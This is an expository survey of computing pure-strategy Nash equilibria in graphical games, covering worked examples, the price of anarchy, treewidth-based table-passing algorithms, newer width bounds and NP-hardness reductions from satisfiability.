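# Computing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria and Bounding the Price of Anarchy in Graphical and Local-Interaction Games

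## Games on graphs, pure equilibria and the price of anarchy

A graphical game has many players, and each player's payoff depends only on her own action and the actions of her neighbours in a graph. The graph can represent geography, an organisation chart or a computer network. For example, a salesperson competes mostly with the salespeople in adjoining regions, and a machine on a network shares its load with the machines next to it. Some of these games have a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, or pure equilibrium for short, which is an outcome where no player would gain by changing her action alone.

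Computer scientists have worked on two problems about these games since the early 2000s. The first is to decide whether a given game has a pure equilibrium and to find one if it does. How hard this is depends heavily on the shape of the graph. The second is to bound the price of anarchy, which measures how far the total payoff at an equilibrium can fall below the best available. The gap may be large because each player pursues only their own payoff.

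### Writing the game down

The standard way to describe a game is to list each player's payoff under every profile, that is, every combination of one action per player. With n players and m actions each, there are m^n profiles, so the n payoff tables together hold n·m^n numbers. This is infeasible for large n, and wasteful when most players' payoffs do not depend on what most of the others do.

Kearns, Littman and Singh's *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (2001) introduced a shorter form, the graphical game. It consists of a graph with one vertex for each player and, for each player, a payoff table that covers only her own actions and those of her neighbours. The paper uses undirected graphs, but influence need not be mutual, and a directed graph can record that. In Lampis and Lu's *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* (2026), an arc from u to v means that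 u's payoff depends on v's action. Some of the literature reverses the arcs, so "in-degree" there means out-degree here. An undirected edge amounts to a pair of arcs, one in each direction.

The neighbourhood size, Δ, is the largest number of other players on whom any one player's payoff depends. A player with Δ neighbours has a table of m^(Δ+1) entries, where the extra one in the exponent stands for the player herself, so the whole game takes at most n·m^(Δ+1) numbers. For 20 players with 2 actions and 3 neighbours each, this is 20 × 2^4 = 320 numbers, while the full tables would hold 20 × 2^20 = 20,971,520. Any game can be written in this form on a complete graph, where every player is a neighbour of every other, but the tables are then full size, so the form saves space only when the graph is sparse.

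A small example helps. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2005), in *Pure Nash Equilibria: Hard and Easy Games*, imagine five friends who each choose between a film and an opera. Frank would like to join both Pauline and Robert; failing that, he would rather see a film with Pauline or an opera with Robert. Pauline wants to be wherever Frank is and prefers films. Robert wants to avoid Frank and prefers operas. Mary wants to go where Robert goes, ideally to the opera. George only hopes that Frank and Pauline end up together, best of all at the film, and his own evening makes no difference to him. Frank's table has two neighbours in it and so eight entries:

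| Frank chooses | Pauline film, Robert film | Pauline film, Robert opera | Pauline opera, Robert film | Pauline opera, Robert opera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| opera | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

George's table also has eight entries, and the other three have four each, for a total of 28 entries compared with 160 in the full tables. No arc points to Mary or George because no other player's payoff depends on what they do.

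### Pure equilibria, and games without one

In a given action profile, let a be a player's action, b the actions of her neighbours and M her payoff table. She cannot gain by changing her action if M(a, b) ≥ M(x, b) for every action x open to her. The profile is a pure equilibrium if this holds for every player. The inequality allows ties, so a player may be indifferent at equilibrium. The definition considers only changes by one player at a time, so a profile can be an equilibrium even if two players would both gain by switching together.

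Checking a profile is quick, because each player's test uses one column of her own table. In the evening-out game, we can find all the equilibria by hand. If Frank goes to the film, Pauline follows him, Robert goes to the opera to get away, and Mary follows Robert. Frank's column is then the second, where both choices give him a payoff of 2, so he has no reason to switch. If Frank goes to the opera instead, Pauline joins him there while Robert and Mary see the film. Frank's column is then the third, where both choices give him a payoff of 1, so again he has no reason to switch. George can choose either the film or the opera in each case, so the game has four pure equilibria.

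Other games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; the first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. In each of the four profiles, the loser would have won by turning her coin over, so none is an equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors also has no pure equilibrium for two players. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a tie or loss is worth 0. The only best reply to rock is paper, to paper is scissors, and to scissors is rock, so no two actions are best replies to each other. Davis, Goldman and colleagues (2011) point out in *Equilibria and Efficiency Loss in Games on Networks* that a pure equilibrium does exist when three people play on a triangle, each using a single action against both of the others. In this equilibrium, one plays rock, one paper and one scissors. The player with rock beats scissors and loses to paper, for a payoff of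 1. If she switched to scissors she would still get 1, by beating paper, and if she switched to paper she would get 0. By symmetry, the other two players cannot gain by switching either.

This equilibrium is fragile because it depends on a tie in payoffs. If a loss gives −1 instead of 0, the rock player gets 0 from rock and would get 1 from scissors, and no other profile on the triangle is an equilibrium either. Whether a pure equilibrium exists therefore depends on the exact payoffs as well as on which strategy beats which.

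The graph can create a pure equilibrium, as here, but it can also destroy one. Davis and colleagues determined which graphs can do this for symmetric two-player games, where both players have the same options and payoffs. A bipartite graph, whose vertices split into two sides with every edge running between them, always preserves the existence of a pure equilibrium. If the two-player game has a pure equilibrium in which one player chooses a and the other b, then everyone on one side can choose a and everyone on the other b. Each player then faces the two-player situation once per neighbor and has no reason to switch. For any graph that is not bipartite, they construct a two-player game that has a pure equilibrium by itself but none on that graph.

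Every symmetric two-player game has a pure equilibrium on some graph. For rock-paper-scissors, one such graph has two sides of three players, with every player on one side joined to every player on the other. If each side has one rock, one paper and one scissors, every player faces one opponent of each kind, so all three actions give the same payoff and no one gains by switching. This remains an equilibrium if losing carries a penalty. In the general construction, the proportions of players choosing each action on each side match the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium of the two-player game.

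Davis and colleagues argue against letting players randomise because choices such as a phone provider or an operating system are costly to change, and it is hard to picture a whole population making them by tossing coins. Without randomisation, however, an equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist. Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium in randomised choices, although computing one is itself hard.

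### Polymatrix, coordination and cut games

In a general graphical game, a player's payoff can depend on the neighbours' actions in any way. For example, how much Frank likes the film depends on where Pauline and Robert both are. Many results need more structure, and four narrower classes come up often.

A polymatrix game is a graphical game in which each player's payoff is the sum of two-player payoffs, one for each edge, and she must use the same action on all her edges. *Constrained Pure Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2016) traces the idea to Janovskaya in 1968. If every player has m actions, a player with Δ neighbours needs only Δ payoff tables of m² entries each. With 3 actions and 10 neighbours, that is 90 entries in total, compared with 3^11 = 177,147 in a general table.

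Local-interaction games are narrower still, because every edge carries the same symmetric two-player game. One small table and a graph therefore describe the whole game. Rock-paper-scissors on the triangle is an example.

In a coordination game, a player gains from each neighbour who chooses the same action as she does. A standard example is choosing a technology, where it pays to have what one's friends have. In some versions the reward depends on the action on which the neighbours agree, edges carry different weights, or players have different sets of actions to choose from. On undirected graphs a pure equilibrium always exists because the game has a potential function, a number that rises whenever one player improves her own payoff. Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues (2015) proved this in *Coordination Games on Graphs* for a version in which coordination is purely local. On directed graphs,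 where influence can be one-way, a pure equilibrium may not exist. Simon and Wojtczak (2016) note in *Efficient Local Search in Coordination Games on Graphs* that it is hard to decide whether one does, even when all weights equal one.

In a cut game, a player gains from each neighbour who chooses a different action. The name comes from the two-action case, where the players' choices divide the graph into two groups, an edge between the groups is "cut", and each player wants as many of her own edges cut as possible. With k actions it is usually called a k-colouring game, since players who avoid their neighbours' colours are trying to colour the graph. On a triangle with two actions, at least one edge must stay uncut, so the players can't all have both their edges cut, but any split of two against one is a pure equilibrium.

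Matching pennies belongs to neither class because one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. This mixture causes the instability.

### Measuring the loss

The welfare of a profile is the sum of the players' payoffs. The price of anarchy is the highest welfare of any profile divided by the welfare of the worst pure equilibrium. The price of stability is that same maximum divided by the welfare of the best pure equilibrium.

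In a two-player coordination game, each player chooses A or B. Each gets 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. Both (A, A) and (B, B) are pure equilibria, because a player who deviates alone gets 0. Welfare, the sum of the payoffs, is 2 at (A, A) and 4 at (B, B), which is the maximum. The price of anarchy is the maximum welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, or 4/2 = 2. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead, so it is 4/4 = 1.

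The evening-out game gives the same two figures. When Frank and Pauline go to the film and the others go to the opera, everybody gets the maximum payoff of 2 and welfare is 10. In the equilibria where Frank goes to the opera, everybody gets 1 and welfare is 5.

The price of stability can exceed 1. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0, defection is always the better reply. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, which has total welfare 2, while the maximum is 6. The price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 3.

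When welfare at equilibrium is positive, these ratios are at least 1, and larger values are worse. Some papers use the reciprocal, so that a loss of half appears as 1/2 instead of 2. If the worst equilibrium has welfare zero while a better profile exists, the price of anarchy is infinite. If there is no pure equilibrium, neither ratio is defined, which is one reason why the existence question comes first. Adding a constant to every payoff changes the ratios but not the equilibria. In the two-player coordination game, adding 10 to every payoff lowers the price of anarchy from 2 to 24/22, about 1.09. A bound on the price of anarchy is therefore informative only when zero payoff has a natural meaning, such as having no neighbour in agreement.

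For a single game, these are two numbers. Most theorems give a bound for a whole class of games, such as one two-player game played on every possible graph. The price of anarchy of a class is the worst price of anarchy among its games.

### What "hard" means

Complexity theory measures an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning at most about N^c steps for an input of length N and a fixed c. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that quickly. Deciding whether a graphical game has a pure equilibrium is in NP, because an algorithm can check a proposed profile by testing each player's alternatives.

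The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Every problem in NP can be encoded as any one of them, so a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all. One example, from the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Gottlob and colleagues proved that deciding whether a graphical game has a pure equilibrium is also NP-complete. Most researchers believe that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but this question, known as P versus NP, was still open in December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. NP-completeness therefore rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP.

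The difficulty of finding a pure equilibrium depends on the length of the input. If the input is the full set of payoff tables, an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time by checking all m^n profiles, because the input is at least that long. The graphical form can be much shorter. A game with 100 players, 2 actions and 3 neighbours each fits into 1,600 numbers but has 2^100 profiles, roughly 1.3 × 10^30. Large games can therefore be written down compactly, but finding their pure equilibria can be hard.

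NP-completeness concerns the worst case over all inputs, and particular games may be much easier. Parameterised complexity is an attempt to identify them. Running time is measured in terms of both the input length N and a number k that describes the input, such as how tangled the graph is. The aim is a running time of f(k)·N^c, where f may grow arbitrarily fast but c does not depend on k. A running time such as N^k does not qualify, because the exponent grows with k.

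Finding 10 mutual friends among 1,000 people by trying every group means checking about 2.6 × 10^23 groups. An algorithm that took 2^k·N steps to find k mutual friends among N people would need only about a million. Nobody has found a fixed-parameter algorithm for this problem, meaning one that takes f(k) times a polynomial in N steps for some function f, and researchers believe that none exists. A problem is W[1]-hard for a parameter if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would yield one for the mutual-friends problem. W[1]-hardness is therefore evidence that a small parameter does not make the problem tractable in general, though the problem may still be polynomial for any one fixed value of k.

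### Treewidth

The most important parameter for graphical games is treewidth, which measures how close a graph is to being a tree. A tree decomposition of a graph is a tree whose nodes are sets of vertices, called bags. Every vertex must lie in some bag, the two ends of every edge must lie together in some bag, and the bags containing any given vertex must form a connected piece of the tree. The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest width of any of its tree decompositions. Pathwidth is defined the same way, but with the bags arranged in a line, so it is never smaller than treewidth.

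A path with vertices 1, 2, 3 and so on has treewidth 1, with bags {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and so on. The definition subtracts one so that every tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1. A cycle has treewidth 2, because each bag can contain vertex 1 and two consecutive vertices from the rest of the cycle, giving {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 4, 5} and so on. The graph of the five friends also has treewidth 2, with bags {Frank, Pauline, George}, {Frank, Robert} and {Robert, Mary}. Treewidth ignores the direction of arcs, so Frank, Pauline and George form a triangle and must share a bag.

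If the vertices of an r × r grid are numbered row by row, the windows of r + 1 consecutive vertices form the bags of a tree decomposition of width r, because each vertex shares a window with its neighbours to the right and below. No decomposition has smaller width, so the grid's treewidth is exactly r, which grows without limit as the grid does.

A decomposition is useful because the vertices shared by two adjacent bags separate the graph into two sides. An algorithm can try every possibility for the few players at those vertices and treat the two sides separately, so its running time grows exponentially with the size of the bags instead of the number of players.

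A graph's treewidth can be much smaller or much larger than its largest neighbourhood. A star with one player in the middle and 100 around her has treewidth 1, but if the middle player's payoff depends on all the others, her payoff table has 2^101 entries even with two actions per player. In a 30 × 30 grid, no player has more than four neighbours, so with two actions per player the 900 tables hold fewer than 29,000 numbers in total, but the treewidth is 30.

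## Finding an equilibrium when the graph is close to a tree

A player is content with a profile if she cannot gain by changing her action alone, which depends only on what she and her neighbours do. An algorithm can therefore search for a pure equilibrium one small group of players at a time. It first turns each player's payoff table into a list of the local profiles in which she is content. It then groups the players into overlapping bags, passes tables between the bags to rule out combinations of actions that cannot be part of an equilibrium, and assembles an equilibrium from those that remain.

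A four-player game is enough to show every step. A, B, C and D stand on a path in that order, and each chooses 0 or 1. A wants to copy B. B wants to play 1 if A and C differ and 0 if they agree. C wants to play 1 if B and D agree and 0 if they differ. D wants to do the opposite of C. Each player gets 1 for doing what she wants and 0 otherwise.

### One constraint per player

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, the values that each variable can take, and constraints. Each constraint covers a few variables and lists the combinations of values they may take. A solution gives every variable a value so that all the constraints hold. In Sudoku, for example, each cell is a variable.

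Gottlob and colleagues translate a graphical game into a problem of this kind. Each player becomes a variable whose value is her action. Each player also contributes one constraint, which covers herself and her neighbours. To build it, the algorithm goes through her payoff table one column at a time, where a column fixes what her neighbours do, and keeps only the entries with the highest payoff in that column. For the four players on the path, this gives:

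| Player | Players covered | Local profiles in which she is content |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B | 00, 11 |
| B | A, B, C | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| C | B, C, D | 001, 010, 100, 111 |
| D | C, D | 01, 10 |

Ties make the lists longer. In the evening-out game, Frank is content in six of his eight local profiles, and George is content in all eight because his own choice makes no difference to him.

A profile solves the constraint problem exactly when it is a pure equilibrium, since both require every player to play a best response. The translation takes little computation, because the algorithm only has to read the payoff tables it already has. No constraint is empty, since every column has a highest entry, so a game has no equilibrium only when its constraints conflict with one another.

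### Choosing the bags

The algorithm can check a constraint only if one bag contains all the players in that constraint. A tree decomposition of the game's own graph does not guarantee this. For example, the path A-B-C-D has a decomposition with bags {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, D}, but B's constraint covers A, B and C, and no bag contains all three.

The solution is to decompose the co-neighbour graph instead. This graph joins any two players who appear together in some player's payoff table. In the example, it has the three edges of the path, plus an edge between A and C because both appear in B's table and an edge between B and D because both appear in C's table. A and D never appear in the same table, so no edge joins them. The bags {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} form a tree decomposition of this graph.

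The same approach works for every game. The players in each constraint form a clique in the co-neighbour graph, so any tree decomposition of that graph has a bag that contains all of them.

### Passing tables from bag to bag

The algorithm now writes a table for each bag, listing the combinations of actions that satisfy the constraints inside it. In the bag {A, B, C}, B's constraint allows 000, 011, 101 and 110. A's constraint requires A and B to match, which leaves 000 and 110. In the bag {B, C, D}, C's constraint allows 001, 010, 100 and 111, and D's constraint requires C and D to differ, which leaves 001 and 010.

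The two bags share B and C. The only pairs for these players in the first table are 00 and 10, so C must play 0 for A and B both to be content. The algorithm passes these pairs to the second bag and deletes every entry there that matches neither. This removes 010, where B plays 0 and C plays 1, and leaves only 001, where B and C play 0 and D plays 1.

Because an entry has survived, the game has an equilibrium. To find it, the algorithm goes back to the first bag and looks for an entry with B and C both at 0. The only one is 000, so A plays 0 too. The equilibrium is (0, 0, 0, 1). It is unique because the algorithm never had more than one entry to choose from.

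The method can also prove that there is no equilibrium. Suppose C's payoffs change so that she always prefers 1. The second table then contains 010 and 110, both with C at 1. The first bag still allows only pairs with C at 0, so the second table loses all its entries. This happens because, when C plays 1, B wants to do the opposite of A while A wants to copy B, so they are playing matching pennies.

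Larger games have a tree of bags. The algorithm picks one bag as the root and works towards it, starting from the bags farthest away. In each bag's table, it keeps only the entries that have a match in every table directly below. This works because the players that two adjacent bags share are the only connection between the two sides. If the root's table ends up empty, the game has no equilibrium. Otherwise, every entry left in it belongs to at least one equilibrium.

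A second pass, from the root outwards, deletes the remaining entries that belong to no equilibrium. The algorithm can then choose any entry at the root, a matching entry in each bag below it, and so on, without undoing a choice. Gottlob and colleagues based this procedure on Yannakakis's 1981 algorithm for database queries. The procedure can also list all the equilibria in time polynomial in the combined size of the game and the list, though the list may be exponentially long.

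They also suggest choosing among several equilibria by taking the root entry with the highest payoff for one player whose constraint lies in the root bag. No other equilibrium is then better for everybody, because none is better for her. This is a weak guarantee, as the other players may do badly. Finding the equilibrium with the highest welfare requires tables that also keep track of payoffs.

### What the method costs

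A bag with w + 1 players has a table of at most m^(w+1) entries, where m is the number of actions and w is the width of the decomposition. The total time is m^(w+1) times a polynomial in the size of the game. For 1,000 players on a path with two actions each, the 998 bags of three players have at most 7,984 entries in total, while the game has 2^1000 profiles.

Here w is a width of the co-neighbour graph, but the treewidth tw of the game's own graph is usually easier to know. The standard way to bound w in terms of tw is to take a tree decomposition of the game's graph and add to each bag all the neighbours of its players. Each player has at most Δ neighbours, so a bag of tw + 1 players grows to at most (Δ + 1)(tw + 1) players. Up to a factor that does not depend on the treewidth, this gives a running time of m^((Δ+1)tw). Lampis and Lu attribute this bound to both of the original algorithms.

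The treewidth of the co-neighbour graph can be this much larger. In a star with n players around a central one, everyone appears in the central player's table, so the co-neighbour graph is complete and has treewidth n, while the star itself has treewidth 1.

This is less of a problem than it looks, because the middle player's payoff table grows just as fast. The bound m^((Δ+1)(tw+1)) is m^(Δ+1), the size of the largest payoff table, raised to the power tw + 1. So for any fixed treewidth, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game, however many neighbours the players have.

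### Players on whom nobody depends

Before any of this, the algorithm can shrink the game by removing any player whose choice affects no one else's payoff. Such a player always has a best reply to the others' choices, so removing her does not affect whether an equilibrium exists. This may leave other players on whom nobody depends, and the algorithm can remove them as well.

In the evening-out game, nobody's payoff depends on what George or Mary does. Removing them leaves Pauline, Frank and Robert on a path with Frank in the middle and lowers the treewidth from 2 to 1. A single bag contains all three, and its table has two entries. Adding Mary's and George's best replies gives the four equilibria already found by hand.

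If the graph of who depends on whom has no directed cycles, this removes every player, and the game always has a pure equilibrium. Jiang and Safari (2010), in *Pure Nash Equilibria: Complete Characterization of Hard and Easy Graphical Games*, studied classes of graphs with bounded neighbourhood size, allowing any payoffs and any number of actions. They proved that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the graphs left after the removals have bounded treewidth and, under standard complexity assumptions, only then. If the description of a game also records which players have identical payoff tables, some graphs of large treewidth become easy too.

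### Counting tables instead of players

Treewidth counts the players in a bag. Gottlob and colleagues use a less restrictive measure, hypertree width, which counts how many players' neighbourhoods it takes to cover the bag, where a neighbourhood includes the player herself. If k neighbourhoods cover a bag, the algorithm can build the bag's table by combining k constraints. Each constraint has no more entries than the payoff table it came from, so the result has at most N^k entries, where N is the size of the game. The procedure therefore takes polynomial time for any fixed hypertree width.

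The hypertree width of a game is never more than its treewidth plus one. If we replace each player in a bag of a tree decomposition with her whole neighbourhood, a bag of tw + 1 players becomes a bag that tw + 1 neighbourhoods cover, and Gottlob and colleagues show that the enlarged bags still form a valid decomposition. The treewidth, however, can exceed the hypertree width by any amount. If all n players depend on one another, the treewidth is n − 1, but a single neighbourhood covers everybody and the hypertree width is 1. Such a game was already easy, though, because each payoff table lists every combination of all the players' actions.

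Gottlob and colleagues add a sixth player, Laura, to the game of five friends. She would like to see a film with George or an opera with Pauline and Mary. Adding her raises the treewidth from 2 to 3 and the hypertree width from 1 to 2. But nobody depends on Laura, so removing her, then George and Mary, leaves the same three players on a path. Neither width takes account of the direction of influence, so it is worth first removing players nobody depends on.

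Gottlob and colleagues also proved that deciding whether these games have an equilibrium is complete for a class called LOGCFL, meaning that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it. LOGCFL contains the problems that reduce, using very little memory, to checking whether a string belongs to a context-free language, the kind of language that describes the syntax of most programming languages. The result holds for games on trees and for every fixed bound on treewidth or hypertree width.

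This means many processors can share the work. With polynomially many processors, the running time grows only as the square of the logarithm of the input length. Passing tables one after another is much slower, taking about n rounds if the bags form a long line.

To prove hardness, Gottlob and colleagues encode a Boolean circuit of a certain shape, together with its input, as a game on a tree. In any equilibrium, the players' actions represent an evaluation of the circuit. Two extra players have no reason to deviate if the output is true, but play matching pennies with each other if it is false. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so the game has one exactly when the circuit can output true.

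### The probabilistic route

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou reached the same kind of algorithm using ideas from statistics. Jiang and Safari recount that the pair turned the game into a Markov random field, which is a probability distribution over many variables in which the probability of an outcome is proportional to a product of factors, each depending on only a few variables. They then applied a standard algorithm for such fields.

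The weight of a profile is the product of one factor for each player. A player's factor is 1 if she is playing a best response and some small number ε if she is not. If ε is 0, every equilibrium has weight 1 and every other profile has weight 0, so the weights sum to the number of equilibria. The junction tree algorithm, which statisticians use to compute probabilities in Markov random fields, adds up the weights bag by bag on a tree decomposition of the co-neighbour graph.

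To decide whether an equilibrium exists, the algorithm only needs to check whether each sum is zero, so one bit per entry is enough, and the additions become the table passing of the four-player example. Turning weights into probabilities requires dividing by the total weight, which is impossible if the total is zero. The junction tree algorithm leaves this division to the end, so a zero total just means that there is no equilibrium. A positive ε is also useful, because random sampling then tends towards profiles with few discontented players, even on graphs far from a tree.

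This approach led to a new class of easy games. If m and Δ stay bounded while the treewidth grows like log n, the table size m^((Δ+1)tw) is still polynomial in n. For example, with two actions, three neighbours per player and a treewidth of log₂ n, the table size is 2^(4 log₂ n) = n⁴.

The bound on m is essential. By Jiang and Safari's theorem, if the number of actions can grow, finding an equilibrium is hard even on a class of graphs whose treewidth grows as slowly as log n, unless removing the players on whom nobody depends brings the treewidth down to a constant.

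### Finding a tree decomposition

The algorithm needs a tree decomposition, and finding one of minimum width is NP-hard in general. Molter and Zivan (2025) review algorithms for small treewidth k in *Treewidth Parameterized by Feedback Vertex Number*. The fastest exact algorithm in terms of k, published by Korhonen and Lokshtanov in 2023, takes 2^(O(k²))·n⁴ steps, where O(k²) means at most a constant times k². Whether an exact algorithm can run in 2^(O(k)) times a polynomial in n is a major open question.

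Approximate decompositions are faster to compute. Korhonen (2021), in *A Single-Exponential Time 2-Approximation Algorithm for Treewidth*, gave an algorithm that takes 2^(O(k))·n steps and returns a decomposition at most twice as wide as the best one. Its running time grows as about 1782^k, which *Optimized 2-Approximation of Treewidth* (2024) reduces to about 81^k. For a treewidth of 5, this factor falls from about 1.8 × 10^16 to about 3.5 × 10^9, ignoring factors polynomial in k.

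Approximation gives a polynomial bound when k is log₂ n. The exact algorithm's bound of 2^(O(k²)) becomes n^(O(log n)), which grows faster than any polynomial. The approximation algorithm's bound of 81^k becomes about n^6.3, which is polynomial, though the degree is high.

A decomposition that is quick to find may make the search for an equilibrium much slower, because doubling the width squares the factor m^((Δ+1)tw). With m = 2, Δ = 3 and a treewidth of 5, the factor is 2^20 for the best decomposition and 2^40 for one twice as wide. For small games it can therefore be better to spend more time finding a narrower decomposition.

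Molter and Zivan's own algorithm finds a best decomposition in 2^(O(f)) steps times a polynomial, where f is the smallest number of vertices one must delete to leave a graph without cycles. It suits a network that is a tree apart from a few hubs. For very large graphs, *Courcelle's Theorem in Truly Linear FPT* (Korhonen, Lokshtanov and Saurabh, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds a decomposition in time proportional to the number of vertices and edges, with no factor that depends on k. The decomposition's width may be 2^(O(k)) times the optimum, so it is useful as a first stage but too wide for passing tables directly. A second algorithm in the paper builds on it to compute the exact treewidth in linear time plus a term that depends only on k.

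### Carrying fewer neighbours

For about twenty years, m^((Δ+1)tw) remained the best correct bound. A 2015 algorithm that was claimed to remove Δ from the exponent turned out to be flawed. Lampis and Lu have now lowered the exponent by finding a better way to turn a decomposition of the game's graph into one of the co-neighbour graph. They left the table passing unchanged.

The standard conversion makes bags larger than necessary on the four-player path. It enlarges the bag {B, C} to {A, B, C, D}, the entire game, although bags of three players suffice. This happens because the conversion puts all of a player's neighbours into every bag that contains her, but her constraint only requires that she and her neighbours appear together in at least one bag.

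In a path decomposition, the bags form a line. Suppose the algorithm reads them from left to right, and player u has three neighbours, x, y and z, who appear in that order. Until y appears, the bags containing u include only x among u's neighbours. When y appears, the algorithm inserts an extra bag containing u, x, y and z, and checks u's constraint there. Since z has not appeared yet, the algorithm has to try every action z might take. After that, the bags no longer need x and y to check u's constraint, and they keep only z until she appears and her own constraint can be checked. Except in the extra bag, u adds one extra player instead of three.

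In general, each bag carries the neighbours already seen or those still to come, whichever group is smaller, which is at most half of them. This reduces the exponent of m from (Δ + 1)pw to ⌊Δ/2 + 1⌋pw, where pw is the width of the path decomposition.

The saving is smaller on trees because three branches can meet, and a player may have a third of her neighbours along each branch. If many players in the bag are in this position, the algorithm has to check them one after another along one of the branches. Until it checks a player, it must keep her neighbours from the other two branches in the bag. The exponent is therefore ⌊2Δ/3 + 1⌋tw, which saves about a third of the neighbours instead of half.

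The table shows this for a graph of width 5 in which each player has two actions and three neighbours. The last column gives the largest table any bag could need, including the extra bags for the checks.

| Conversion | Exponent of m | Leading factor | Largest possible table |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neighbours in every bag | (Δ + 1)tw | 2^20 = 1,048,576 | 2^24 = 16,777,216 |
| Smaller part, on a tree | ⌊2Δ/3 + 1⌋tw | 2^15 = 32,768 | 2^20 = 1,048,576 |
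| Smaller part, on a path | ⌊Δ/2 + 1⌋pw | 2^10 = 1,024 | 2^13 = 8,192 |

The last two columns differ because the extra bags add a few players. The number added depends on Δ but not on the width, and the resulting factor is smaller than the square of the largest payoff table's size, so it affects only the polynomial part of the running time. The extra factor still matters at small widths. On the tree, the leading factor falls 32-fold, but the largest possible table falls only 16-fold.

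The improvement also lowers the degree of the polynomial for games of logarithmic width. When each player has two actions and three neighbours and the treewidth is log₂ n, the leading factor drops from n⁴ to n³, or to n² if the pathwidth is also log₂ n.

Lampis and Lu have a third bound, in terms of cutwidth. For any ordering of the players in a line, we can count the arcs that cross each gap between consecutive players, with mutual influence counting as two arcs. The cutwidth, ctw, is the largest of these counts for the best ordering. At each gap, the algorithm only has to store the actions of players who influence someone on the other side. There are at most ctw of them, so the leading factor is m^ctw, and Δ does not appear in the exponent.

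The best bound depends on the graph. For example, a 10 × 10 grid with two actions per player has 2^100 profiles. If neighbours influence each other, Δ is 4 and the treewidth and pathwidth are both 10, so the standard conversion gives a factor of 2^50 and both new conversions give 2^30. If the players line up row by row, at most 11 edges cross any gap. Each edge counts as two arcs, so the cutwidth is at most 22 and the factor is at most 2^22, about four million.

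Lampis and Lu also give evidence that the exponents for pathwidth and cutwidth cannot be improved. For treewidth, they leave open whether a better algorithm exists.

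## What makes the general problem hard

The running time of the table-passing method grows exponentially with the size of the bags. No known method avoids this on every graph, and there is good reason to think that none can. A logical formula can be converted into a small graphical game that has a pure equilibrium exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast way to decide which games have pure equilibria would therefore also be a fast way to decide which formulas have solutions, and computer scientists have looked for one since the 1970s without success.

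### A checker and two pennies players

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether the variables in a list of clauses, such as "x or not y or z", can each be set to true or false so that every clause is true. This problem is NP-complete even if no clause has more than three variables.

We can turn the clause "x or not y or z" into a game with six players, who each play 0 or 1. X, Y and Z choose the truth values, with 1 for true, and always get a payoff of 1. The checker, C, gets 1 if her action matches the clause's truth value and 0 otherwise. The last two players, P and Q, each get 1 if C plays 1. If C plays 0, they play matching pennies, so P gets 1 if their actions match and Q gets 1 if they differ.

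The clause is false only if X plays 0, Y plays 1 and Z plays 0. For each of the other seven combinations, C's best reply is 1, and P and Q then have no reason to switch from any of their four pairs of actions. This gives 7 × 4 = 28 pure equilibria among the game's 64 profiles. If the clause is false, C's best reply is 0, and whichever of P and Q is losing would gain by switching. C could remove that incentive by playing 1, but this would lower her own payoff by a point, and her payoff does not depend on P or Q. So no pure equilibrium contains the false combination.

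Every player has a best reply to anything the others do, so C cannot rule out a combination of truth values by herself. If the combination is one she should rule out, her best reply is to play 0. The game therefore needs P and Q, who play matching pennies when C plays 0, so that no pure-strategy equilibrium has C playing 0.

For a whole formula, each clause gets its own checker and its own pair of pennies players, while the clauses share the players who choose the truth values. If some choice of values makes every clause true, the game has a pure equilibrium in which every checker plays 1. Conversely, in any pure equilibrium every checker plays 1, and a checker does so only if its clause is true. So the game has a pure equilibrium exactly when the formula has a solution. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a game of 1,300 players whose tables hold 13,000 numbers in total,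 and a program can write them down almost instantly.

Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, even when each player has only two actions and each player's payoff depends on the actions of at most three others.

### How simple a hard game can be

Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, reduced the number of neighbours to two. They started from a Boolean circuit, whose gates each compute "and", "or" or "not" from one or two inputs. Each gate becomes a player who gets 1 for playing the gate's correct output and 0 otherwise. The player at the last gate acts as the checker, and one pair of pennies players is enough for the whole circuit. In the example, one player would compute "x or not y", and the checker would combine her answer with z. Schoenebeck and Vadhan call this degree 3 because they count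 each player as her own neighbour.

The problem becomes hard once a player's payoff can depend on two other players. If each payoff depends on at most one other player, repeatedly removing players on whom nobody depends leaves only separate cycles. These have treewidth at most 2, so table passing solves the game quickly.

The result also holds for undirected graphs in which no player has more than three neighbours, which is how Lampis and Lu state it. The checker may have four neighbours, two inputs and two pennies players. Adding a player who copies the checker, and having the pennies players respond to the copy instead, reduces this to three. Three is again the smallest possible number, because a graph in which every player has at most two neighbours consists of paths and cycles.

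Allowing small errors does not make the problem easier. All payoffs in this game are 0 or 1, so any player who can gain by deviating can gain 1. It is therefore NP-hard even to distinguish games that have a pure equilibrium from games where, in every profile, some player can gain the maximum possible amount.

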